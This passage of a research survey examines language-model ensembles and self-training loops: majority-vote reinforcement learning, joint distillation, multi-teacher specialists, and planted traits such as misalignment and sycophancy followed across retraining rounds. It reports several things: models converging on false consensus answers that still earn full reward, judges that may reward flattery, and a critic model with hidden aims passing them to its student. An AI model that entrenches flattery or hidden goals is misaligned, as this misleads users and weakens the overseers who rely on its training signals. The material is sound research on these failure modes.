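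These results suggest that groups resist collapse better than single models, but the reason is uncertain. In the main experiment, the models generated text without randomness, so the damage looks more like a bias added each round than like random drift. In the pooled estimates above, dividing a fixed number of samples among more members wouldn't slow the drift of their average. Hodel and West think that dissimilar models correct one another's errors. Alternatively, each of sixteen models may have declined more slowly just because it trained on a sixteenth of the text and so changed less per round.

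Here too, all the copies started from the same pre-trained model. Perplexity averages over all the words in a test, so a misconception they shared would barely change it.

### When adding a model makes things worse

A second model can also speed up the decline. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, paired a model that draws pictures from captions with one that writes captions for pictures. They ran ten generations in three arrangements. In the first, each model retrained alone on its own output. In the second, a frozen partner wrote new captions for the generated pictures, or drew new pictures for the generated captions. In the third, both models trained on the results. In the scores below, lower is better for pictures and higher is better for captions.

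| Arrangement | Picture score after ten generations | Caption score after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| With a frozen partner | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both training | 312.5 | 0.009 |

Training with a frozen partner helped, but training with a partner that was also learning did harm. Hu and colleagues attribute the harm to the two models reinforcing each other's errors without a stable reference. Wu and colleagues' theorem fits the benefit of freezing but does not account for the harm from joint training. Based on the pooled estimates, two members would even be expected to drift more slowly than one. This difference may be because the models here did different jobs. A faulty caption became the input for a picture, so each model's errors passed into the other's training data without being averaged. All three arrangements ended with poor scores, and the experiment used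 only 1,000 pictures and captions.

Hu and colleagues also found that adding other image generators to the training mix improved the result, and the best combination scored 194.2. They attribute the improvement to diversity, but the added generators were frozen, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of diversity from that of a stable source.

The picture generator also developed a social bias over the generations when it trained alone. Hu and colleagues asked it for pictures of people in ten occupations and used an automatic classifier to label each person as male or female. After ten generations, the share of women had generally risen, even in occupations where the model already drew mostly women, although the training captions contained no words about gender. The pictures had also become more saturated in colour, and reducing the saturation after every generation partly reversed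 the shift in most occupations. Training added to the bias in the same direction each round, and Hu and colleagues could counteract it because they had measured it against the original model and found a feature to adjust.

### Shared text without retraining

Models can converge through a common pool of text even if their parameters never change. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025), Wang, Pang and colleagues simulated an internet on which three language models, from companies in the United States, China and France, repeatedly commented on the future of Bitcoin. The pool started with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies (7 positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative). In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and wrote one-sentence answers, and one answer from each model joined the pool.

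Over 60 rounds, the measured distance between the models' average answers fell from more than 20 to about 5. At first, one model predicted a stable price while another cited adoption by large companies. By the end, all three wrote almost the same sentence about mainstream adoption, regulation, volatility and security. Each model's own answers also became nearly uniform.

The original posts stayed in the pool, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend for training data, but by the end they made up only a tenth of it. Keeping them didn't preserve the variety of the answers. Wang and colleagues proved that the differences between members disappear in a simplified statistical version, from almost any starting point. They describe such convergence as neither good nor bad in itself, and the proof doesn't establish whether the view the members agree on is correct.

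The experiment used one question, and the amount of text each model read grew from 10 posts to about 100. Reading 100 human posts might also have made the models' answers more similar than reading 10, but Wang and colleagues didn't run that comparison. The answers could also have become more alike just because the models repeated phrases from their prompts, in which case the similarity might disappear once they lost access to the pool. Fine-tuning on the same posts would have changed the models' parameters, so they could have carried the common view into later conversations.

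## Training a model on its own majority vote

A single language model can act as an ensemble because it picks tokens at random, so its answers to the same question vary. Developers can sample many answers, treat the most common one as correct, and train the model to give it more often. This usually helps when the most common answer is already correct, but when it is wrong, the model tends to become certain of it. Since every member of the ensemble is a copy of the same model, these experiments isolate the effect of voting from the effect of differences between models.

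### From pseudo-labels to votes

In self-training, a classifier that trains on its own mistaken label becomes more confident in the mistake. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training in 1998 as a partial solution. Two classifiers each use a different part of each example, called a "view", and label new examples for each other. For a web page, one classifier might use the words on the page and the other the words in links that point to it.

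Blum and Mitchell's analysis required each view to be enough to identify the right label, and the two views to be independent among examples with the same label. One classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the other's training data, and the noise averages out over many examples. Repeated samples from one language model don't meet the independence condition, because they all come from the same question and the same parameters.

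In 2022, Huang and colleagues had a language model write several chains of reasoning for each question, kept those that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related method, test-time reinforcement learning, exceeded the accuracy of the model's initial majority vote, which seems a natural limit for this kind of training.

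### Test-time reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs more probable when they earn a high reward. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing the model's answer with a known solution. Zuo and colleagues used the vote instead, and trained on the test questions themselves without their solutions:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question, each with its reasoning.
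2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest.
4. Using 32 of the samples, adjust the parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which now casts new votes.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems of varying difficulty. On graduate-level science questions it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The models in this and the following experiments are small, and today's best models solve such problems easily, so the results matter mainly as evidence about voting.

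The gains shrank as problems got harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They concluded that the method fails when a model has too little prior knowledge of the task.

They also found that wrong labels did less damage than one might expect. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, three of ten sampled answers are 5, and the other seven are all different wrong numbers. The majority vote picks 5, but the other seven answers still correctly get a reward of 0.

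That figure makes the method look safer than it is. With the true label, all ten answers would get 0 and the question would have no effect on the model, whereas the vote pushes the model towards 5. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of scaling rewards makes this push stronger when the majority is weak. If a share f of the samples gives the winning answer, each of those samples gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), which is 1.5 when f is 30% and 0.33 when f is 90%.

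### Where repeated voting leads

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens to a single question. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model's previous version. If each round of training ran to completion, the new probability would be

p′ = pe^(1/β) / (pe^(1/β) + 1 − p).

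Each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. He and colleagues proved that the model ends up always giving the initial majority answer if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more probable. As in the toy majority map, this holds whether or not the answer is true. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

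He et al. also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using the model's confidence as the reward instead of a majority vote. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong.

The first assumption often fails when a model trains on many questions together, because learning from one question can change the answers to others. This is how Zuo and colleagues' models could outperform their initial votes. In another of He and colleagues' experiments, training on problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong still led the model to solve two problems it had not trained on.

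### Unanimous and wrong

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which nearly every label was wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. The share of samples that agreed with the majority rose steadily towards 100%, while label accuracy stayed near zero and the model's accuracy fell to zero. All four training methods they compared collapsed on this task.

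The model's accuracy was already low here, so the growing agreement is more informative than the change in accuracy. The same model lost much more on mathematics questions from a multiple-choice test, where voting reduced its accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

Taking more samples would not have helped. Wang and colleagues note that a vote can be wrong either because the sample does not reflect the model's most probable answer or because that answer is itself wrong. The table shows how often the vote is wrong for a question with two possible answers.

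| Samples in the vote | 60% chance that a sample is right | 40% chance that a sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

More samples make the vote a more reliable measure of what the model tends to say, so if the model tends to be wrong, they make the wrong label more certain. Wang and colleagues point out that the votes alone can't distinguish a decisive wrong majority from a decisive right one.

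### How common false majorities are

False majorities are common on hard problems. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that they become much more common as difficulty increases across three sets of competition problems. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report that the majority answer of a model with 4 billion parameters was wrong on about 25% of all MATH-500 problems, but on 66 of the 134 hardest (49%). That leaves about 16% for the other problems.

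Majority-vote training can hurt a model even when its average accuracy is good. Liao and colleagues also tried it on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, and the model's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%.

A rising average can also hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, accuracy dropped on 21.6% of problems that the models could initially solve, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% of problems that they initially could not. For the weakest model on MATH-500, accuracy dropped on 53.8% of problems, although overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

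Many of those declines must have been partial, because losing all 53.8% of the problems completely would have capped the model's overall accuracy at 46.2%. On problems where accuracy declined or that the model never learned, though, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at the start of training and almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy on such problems rarely recovered. The strongest of the three models was almost unaffected because it already answered most problems correctly.

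### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wilson and colleagues offer the best argument that false majorities matter less than these results suggest. A training step combines the effects of many questions. With 64 or more questions per step, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore has little influence unless many wrong labels push the model the same way. The combined push of 100 labels, each pushing by one unit, is about 10 units if their directions are unrelated and 100 units if they all push in the same direction.

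To test this, they compared the direction of an update under various faulty rewards with its direction under correct ones. A score of 1 means the directions match, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they partly oppose each other.

| Source of the rewards | Share of wrong rewards | Match with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, flipped at random | 20% | about 1 |
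| Correct rewards, flipped according to answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to answer length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | about 1 |

Flipping rewards by length meant withholding them from the longest correct answers and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. Errors that followed this rule did far more damage than the same number of random errors, while majority-vote errors had a similar effect to the random ones.

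Wilson and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on its own majority votes on other problems. Of the 66 hard problems where the majority answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 training steps, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. So training a model on its own votes can remove some of its errors without outside help, if what it learns from other questions corrects them.

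Training on correct labels still helped more. Over all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the model's vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct labels raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and they expect voting to do worse when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. Lin and colleagues' models did, which may be why the damage to them was greater. An ensemble distillation loop that returns to a fixed set of questions every round would run the same risk.

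The argument is also less reassuring about misaligned traits than about mathematical mistakes. For example, sycophancy would push the model in a similar direction on thousands of questions, much as the length rule did. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions.

### Agreement as the goal

Training for longer can make a model worse even after a good start. He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with correct labels. Later, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) documents the same pattern, with agreement among the model's answers jumping suddenly as accuracy on other problems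 collapsed.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) contains an extreme example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model gave 0 as its final answer to a question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning had reached the correct results, 68.4 grams for the first and a formula for the second. All the samples ended in 0, so they all received the full reward.

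The model's most common answer to both questions before training was probably not 0. The theorem by He and colleagues describes how an existing majority grows, but here training seems to have led the model to an answer that could win any vote. Correcting every shared error before the first round would therefore not be enough to keep a loop free of them.

### Abstaining from weak majorities

One remedy is to ignore votes that are too close. Yan and colleagues accepted a majority answer as a label only if it appeared in at least 37.5% of samples and led the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalised answers that were both rare and low-confidence, reasoning that it is easier to recognise a wrong answer than to find the right one. The table shows accuracy with 32 samples per question. Minerva is a set of problems that require knowledge of physics.

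| Model and test | Before training | Majority vote | With abstention and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AIME 2025 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 21.4% | 31.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva | 10.1% | 14.5%, then a decline | 41.6% |

On hard problems, both the abstention rule and the penalties seem necessary for these gains. When Yan and colleagues removed the penalties but kept the abstention rule, the smaller model scored only 1.2% on AIME 2025, below its score before training. With the penalties but no abstention, it scored 3.9%. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

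The rule can also abstain too often. Yan and colleagues think this happened with the smaller model on Minerva, because the model was weak in physics and the correct answer could appear in several equivalent forms, which split the vote.

More fundamentally, abstention only catches weak false majorities. If 90% of samples give the same wrong answer, that answer easily passes both thresholds, while a correct answer with 30% of the votes fails. Training also strengthens false majorities, so a rule that would have rejected one in the first round may accept it later.

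Lin and colleagues tracked how often the winning answer changed over time. In the weakest model, the correct answer appeared in 41% of samples while the winner was still changing, but in only 3% after the winner had settled. Their method gives less weight to unstable votes, gives small rewards to strong runners-up, and often skips questions that were once contested but now have a firm winner. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.1% with this method and 15.6% with ordinary voting. For the weakest model, the share of problems on which it got worse fell from 60% to 28%.

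This method provides no check on whether the answer a model consistently gives is right, and it helps little when the model rarely produces the correct answer. Lin and colleagues found it most useful for models that started with 30% to 70% accuracy. Programs that check the answers would supply the missing information, but they are a source of correction from outside the model.

### Values and members with different training

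All these experiments used questions with short final answers that a program can compare. He and colleagues note that many other tasks have no suitable criterion for voting. Two pieces of advice are rarely identical, so somebody would have to decide which differences matter before counting votes, for instance by sorting answers by whether they flatter the user. If a model flattered users in 60% of its answers and training rewarded the more common type, then by the same arithmetic it would probably come to flatter them nearly always, though none of these studies tested this.

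Researchers also recognised the false majorities only because they had the correct solutions. Without an answer key, they could not tell from the vote alone whether a model was settling on a good value or a bad one, because agreement would rise in the same way. They could still judge samples of its answers.

An ensemble of differently trained models might produce answers that a single model wouldn't. In the Colombian law test, at least one model usually had the right answer when the vote was wrong. Samples from a single model can't show whether a distillation loop would learn from a model that was right or train it to agree with the others.

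## Groups of language models that distil their joint answers

Language models that repeatedly train on their joint answers improve, at least over the three to five rounds that researchers have tried. Their scores rose on truthfulness and mathematics, and they learned to solve some problems that no member could solve before. Researchers do not yet know whether an error shared by all members survives, because the studies did not track one and outside information entered the loop at several points. To build the models they release, AI companies now use a related method in which several specialist models teach one student. Tests and verifiers correct the specialists on mathematics and code, but on questions of value much of the correction comes from language models acting as judges.

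### The single-multi evolution loop

The first section described the single-multi evolution loop by Feng and colleagues. Their main experiments compared four aggregators: routing, debate, averaging of token probabilities, and merging of parameters. To train the router, they used a reward model, a network that scores answers, to find the member with the best answer to each training question. Debates ran for three iterations, and then the member that did best on a development set summarised all the answers into a joint answer.

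The main pool consisted of three copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data. A second pool combined general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Only routing and debate were possible with this second pool, because averaging requires a shared vocabulary and merging requires a shared architecture. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which makes them far weaker than today's leading models.

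Across 15 tasks, which included exam questions, mathematics, factual recall and truthfulness, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the group by 14.9%. With routing and debate, the pool of specialists gained 19.6% and the general-purpose pool 10.0%. Routing and merging worked best, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the stronger teachers these methods produced. Averaging worked worst. With averaging, the specialist pool's group score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 73.7% to 27.1%, close to chance.

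Members learned from the joint answers in three ways. In the simplest, they trained only on the joint text. In the second, they trained on an equal mix of joint answers, the strongest member's answers and their own, which did 4.7% better on average. In the third, on-policy distillation, the student wrote an answer and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each token. This method did up to 5.2% better than the other two.

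Feng and colleagues included each member's own answers to preserve its specialisation, since members that all learn from the same text may lose their differences. The toy loop suggests that this only delays the loss. In that loop, averaging took members with error rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to a common rate of 0.6. With the mixture, their rates would be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 after one round and would approach 0.45. If members left out their own answers and trained on equal parts of the other two sources, they would all reach 0.45 in one round. The rate falls below 0.6 because the mixture gives extra weight to the strongest member, which someone has to identify. If all three members start at 0.6, all the sources have the same error rate and the mixture leaves it unchanged.

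### Truthfulness and the spread between members

The most relevant evidence on shared misconceptions comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common human falsehoods. The paper names a different safety task, which tests when a model should decline a request, but the safety column of its results contains TruthfulQA scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about harmful behaviour.

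The specialists initially averaged 56.8% on TruthfulQA. The table gives the group's scores when its members trained only on joint answers.

| Aggregator | Group before the loop | Group after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 54.5% | 68.9% |
| Debate | 45.1% | 68.1% |
| Averaging | 51.7% | 66.3% |
| Merging | 51.3% | 69.6% |

Every group's first joint answers were less accurate than its members' average, so the members can't have improved just by copying better answers. With routing, for example, the members rose to 67.4% on average, although the first joint answers they learned from were right only 54.5% of the time. They may have learned from other questions to reason more carefully. They may also have learned to present their answers in a form the grading program accepts, in which case they could still hold the same misconceptions.

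The members' scores also became much more alike. With routing, the standard deviation of their TruthfulQA scores fell from 5.5 points to 0.5, or to 0.6 when they also trained on their own answers. Training on the same text makes it likely that the members make the same mistakes, though similar scores don't prove it. The general-purpose models kept more of their differences. After debate and training on the mixture, the standard deviation of their mathematics scores fell only from 10.2 points to 10.1.

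### Problems that no member could solve

Feng and colleagues also counted the problems that the models could not solve individually or as a group. The count fell over the rounds, and they report that the loop helped solve 66.5% of the question-answering and reasoning problems that were initially too hard. This is the best evidence so far that a loop can reduce failures shared by all its members.

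The 66.5% probably overstates the effect, because the models pick tokens partly at random and can solve a problem on a second attempt without having learned anything. Suppose three members and the group each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. All four fail on 41% of problems, and when they retry those, at least one succeeds 59% of the time. But chance alone wouldn't make the total number of unsolved problems fall, so some of the improvement is probably real. The counts also combine problems on which all members gave the same wrong answer with those on which their wrong answers differed. Only the shared wrong answers are universal errors that a vote would turn into training targets.

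In one example of such an improvement, models had to say whether sampling a certain signal 2,000 times a second would distort it. Before the loop, a model took the signal's frequency to be 1,000 hertz and answered yes. Afterwards, a model worked out step by step that the frequency was 500 hertz and correctly answered no.

The other question is how much information gets through a long series of channels, each of which flips a binary digit with some probability. The trained model gave the right answer, zero, but its reasoning was that at least one flip becomes certain as the series grows. This is wrong because flips can cancel each other, and a series that always flipped the digit would lose no information, since the receiver could flip it back. The answer is zero because the output becomes equally likely to be right or wrong. A loop that checks only final answers would keep the model's faulty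 reasoning and train every member on it.

### What came from outside the loop

Of the four aggregators, averaging and merging needed the least outside information. When members trained only on joint answers, the researchers used the development set just to choose which round's models to keep. That choice can't by itself produce a rise of 15 to 18 percentage points in truthfulness, so the training must have contributed. But if a group improved in the second round and got worse in the third, the reported score would come from the second and hide the decline. Feng and colleagues also stopped at three rounds because of limited computing power, while in the majority-vote experiments accuracy sometimes rose for a long time before it collapsed.

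They advise choosing the pool's models carefully to guard against a compromised member, but this doesn't help against an error that every available model has.

### Keeping the members distinct

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, tried to prevent members from becoming alike by giving each one different training data. They made several copies of a base model and divided them into generators, which write first answers, and critics, which revise them. One round works as follows:

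1. Three generators each answer a question.
2. Three critics each revise one generator's answer after reading a summary of the others.
3. A majority vote on the revised answers sets the pseudo-label.
4. Each generator trains on those of its own first answers that match the pseudo-label.
5. Each critic trains on examples in which its revised answer matches the pseudo-label. In some of these the first answer already matched, and in others the critic had changed it.

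The models are not given correct solutions during this training. On competition mathematics of easy to medium difficulty, Phi-3, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 45.6% alone. A group of Phi-3 models scored 58.8% after one round of training and 66.0% after five. With Mistral, the figures were 16.6%, 22.5% and 28.2%. When Subramaniam and colleagues instead trained a single model on the pooled answers, it stopped improving after one round and then got worse.

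The evidence for separate training is stronger in the later rounds. After one round, the group of Phi-3 models was only 2 percentage points ahead of a debate among copies of a single trained model, with a standard error of about 2.2 points on each score. Separate training also isn't clearly better than training every model on the same joint answers. In a comparison on three tasks, the loop by Feng and colleagues outperformed multiagent finetuning and two other methods by 7.7% on average.

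Subramaniam and colleagues found that the critics' answers stayed about as different in meaning as before, and that each critic came to assign lower probability to the others' answers. Both measures compare whole answers, including the reasoning. But every generator trains only on answers that end in the majority's conclusion, so members could reason more differently while agreeing more often on the result.

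The critics' training can teach them to give up correct answers. Suppose the right answer is 12, the three generators answer 12, 5 and 5, and after the debate all three critics say 5. The generator that was right gets no training example from this question, and its critic is trained to treat the change from 12 to 5 as a successful correction. Such examples teach critics to accept good objections on questions where the majority is usually right, but would teach them to conform to the majority's error on a common misconception.

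### Choosing by measured score

A group that selects answers by measured score can adopt a single dissenting member's answer. In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had five small models from different companies improve programs for machine-learning competitions. In each of 200 rounds, every model received the best program so far, notes by the model that wrote it, and a list of recent crashes, then wrote a new version. An evaluator ran all five versions on practice data. If the best one beat the current program, it became the starting point for every model. The models' parameters never changed, so improvements accumulated only in the program.

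Over 22 competitions, the ensemble's final programs had on average 38.1% less error on unseen data than the starting programs. The five models working alone reduced error by an average of 12.2%. Picking the best single model for each competition afterwards would have given a 32.3% reduction, and the ensemble's advantage over that was not statistically significant. The ensemble also wrote five times as many programs as any model working alone.

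Nananukul and Kejriwal found that 59% of improvements built on another model's program. Only 9% of Ministral's programs ran, but it still accounted for 21% of the total improvement. In a competition to identify leaves, it made the two largest improvements.

This rule can correct a shared mistake much more often than a majority vote can. Suppose all five models usually make the same mistake, but each avoids it 5% of the time, independently of the others. At least three avoid it together, as a majority vote would require, in about 0.1% of rounds, while at least one avoids it in about 23%. If the score reflects the improvement, one success is enough, and every model builds on it from then on.

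The score has to measure the right thing. Most questions of value have no score, and even where one exists, such as a program's result on practice data, it can mislead. When Ministral worked alone on the leaf competition, its final program beat the original program on the practice data but had 80% more error on the unseen test data.

### Specialist teachers in released models

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly train several specialists from one shared checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and combine them into a single model. The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, the specialist for that subject assigns a probability to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

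Several technical reports from 2026 describe it:

- *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) includes a teacher for safety among its specialists. After distillation, the student scored higher than the best teacher on 8 of 12 tests, but in a test of web browsing it reached only 45.4% against the teacher's 51.7%.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used more than ten teachers, and distillation entirely replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.
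- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve specialists, including ones for safety, human preference and abstention.
- *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists. Its developers switched off the automatic grading of answers during distillation, so the student learned only from the teachers' probabilities.

These systems do not produce a joint answer. *Solar Open 2* sends each prompt to exactly one specialist, and the others follow the same principle, so the other teachers cannot outvote a specialist's mistake before it reaches the student. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that developers must decide which teacher is relevant and how to handle conflicts between subjects.

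Most of these pipelines also run in one direction, from teachers to student. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, describes a pipeline that is closer to a loop. NVIDIA distilled its specialists into a student, trained new specialists from that student, and distilled both the new and the earlier specialists into the final model. The MiMo report proposes repeating such cycles, with each generation of students becoming stronger teachers for the next.

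The training signal in these systems is blind to errors that student and teacher have in common. In NVIDIA's version, the signal for a token y is

A = log π_T(y) − log π_S(y),

where π_T(y) and π_S(y) are the probabilities that teacher and student give it. If the student gives a false token a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.3, A is −1.10 and training makes the token less likely. If both give it 0.9, A is zero. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because training concentrates on the places where the student departs from the specialist. But in that system the teachers started as copies of the student. Any error that a specialist's own training left untouched is the same in both, so distillation does nothing about it.

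The choice of training questions can have the same effect. For questions with checkable answers, Liang and colleagues kept only those that the specialist answered correctly and the student did not, so questions that both got wrong never entered this part of the training. This selection is efficient, and their student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 42.3% for the best method of merging parameters. They also used a frozen copy of the original student as an extra teacher. Such a copy could preserve old errors, but they limited that risk by using it on questions that the original student had answered correctly.

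Industrial practice differs most clearly from a closed loop in how the specialists learn. NVIDIA's software specialist wrote changes to real programs and earned a reward only if hidden tests passed. To stop it from looking up the solution, the developers deleted later versions of the code and blocked downloads from the website that hosts them. Signals of this kind can correct an error that the student, the specialists and every earlier version of these models share.

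Some safety behaviour is just as easy to check. Another NVIDIA specialist learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, and a record of its actions showed whether it had obeyed them. For helpfulness and safety in open conversation, the MiMo developers used a language model to judge answers against written criteria and reference answers. DeepSeek went further on tasks that are hard to verify and used the model being trained as the judge, guided by written criteria and a small set of human annotations. If such a model tended to flatter, it might reward flattery in its specialists, and the distillation signal would be zero wherever student and specialist flattered equally. Developers would then have to rely on the criteria and annotations to detect the problem.

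## Planted traits followed over many rounds of retraining

A language model that repeatedly trains on its own output usually keeps or gradually loses a trait that researchers planted in it. The trait commonly grows when each round starts from the previous round's parameters and also pushes the model in a consistent direction. These experiments follow one model at a time, so they can't show how an ensemble would behave. But they measure values directly, including misalignment and sycophancy, and a few run for 20 rounds.

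### Why small faults might grow

Before anyone had tested the idea on a range of traits, the forum post *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* argued that when models criticise, rank or vote on their own answers, training on the results could strengthen whatever faults they already have. Researchers on self-training had long warned of this. The post also raised the possibility that a model with hidden aims, used as the critic, could pass those aims on to the model it judges. It acknowledged that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm.

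Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, describes how a slight bias could grow as models filter their successors' training data. If a model is slightly biased against some group of people and removes texts it finds "factually implausible", it will remove slightly too many favourable texts about the group. Its successor will be more biased and will remove more of them when it filters data for the next model. Pope expects the same of any mild preference, including political attitudes and writing styles.

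In a hypothetical example, if half of the texts about the group are hostile at first, and each pass removes 10% of the remaining favourable texts and none of the hostile ones, 74% are hostile after ten passes. This assumes the filter's bias stays constant. If it grew, the hostile share would rise faster. The argument depends on the filter favouring hostile texts in every pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that copies its predecessor's output without filtering it.

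### Seven traits and three kinds of training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested both copying and training with a built-in preference. The title means that repeating the finetuning mostly changes nothing further.

The researchers planted seven traits: misalignment, sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive style they call "bliss", and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. For example, when asked what to do with a work bonus, a model with the misalignment trait recommended putting all of it into a single technology start-up.

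Each experiment began with a short round of fine-tuning on examples of one trait, which produced the seed model. The seed model wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it, and so on.

| Kind of training | What the model learns from | Where each round starts | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Its predecessor's answers to people asking for advice | The original model | The trait stays or fades |
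| Synthetic documents | Free-form texts by its predecessor | The original model | The trait stays or fades |
| Preference training, restarting | Its predecessor's answers, preferred to the original model's | The original model | Little or no growth |
| Preference training, continuing | The same | The previous round's model | The trait often grows |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100, both for the trait and for coherence. If s(Mⱼ) is the trait score after round j, Roe and colleagues count a run as amplification when

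s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed) ≥ 15 for at least one j ≥ 4.

The 15-point threshold is meant to stay above the noise in the scores. It makes false alarms less likely but also hides slow growth. A trait that rose by two points per round would not reach it until the eighth round.

### Copying preserves a trait or weakens it

Roe and colleagues found amplification in only 12 of 270 runs with synthetic documents. Five of the 12 involved bliss, five involved pessimism about NVIDIA and two involved misalignment. Small changes in the amount of data often reversed the result. In one set of runs, misalignment and bliss grew when each model trained on 30 documents but stayed level or faded with 50.

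Supervised fine-tuning was just as sensitive. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and later models on 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

Chance probably explains some of this. When a model learns from only 30 texts, a few unusually strong examples can raise the trait in the next generation, just as small samples made the share of false answers drift in the toy loop. To check, Roe and colleagues repeated the supervised runs in which a trait had grown, using the same seed models but new random choices in later rounds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repetitions. Superstitious optimism did not grow again in any of its 20 repetitions. Hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repetitions when each round restarted from the original model, too often for chance alone to be a good explanation.

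Growth recurred in only 1 of the 170 repetitions that also retrained the seed models. This is weaker evidence that growth is rare than it seems, because many of the retrained models may never have acquired the trait. For hopelessness, adding two seed examples could turn a barely detectable trait into a strong one. The result therefore reflects how hard it is to plant a trait with a dozen or so examples more than what happens to the trait afterwards.

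With more data per round, traits persisted but did not grow stronger. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in the longest runs the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds. Roe and colleagues consider this encouraging because, at worst, each generation shows the trait about as much as the one before.

This result is encouraging only in that the trait did not grow out of control. A trait that keeps its strength for 20 rounds is entrenched, and if the first model had it at a harmful level, so does the twentieth. The evidence for persistence is stronger because every round began with a fresh copy of the original model, which did not have the trait, so only the text could have carried it forward. Restarting from a clean model is an outside anchor, but it was not enough to remove the trait here.

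The trait could still fade after more than twenty rounds, since a chain that passes on a lot of data can take a long time to return to the learners' prior. Where planted traits faded, the models may have been returning to the original model's prior sooner because there was less data to sustain those traits.

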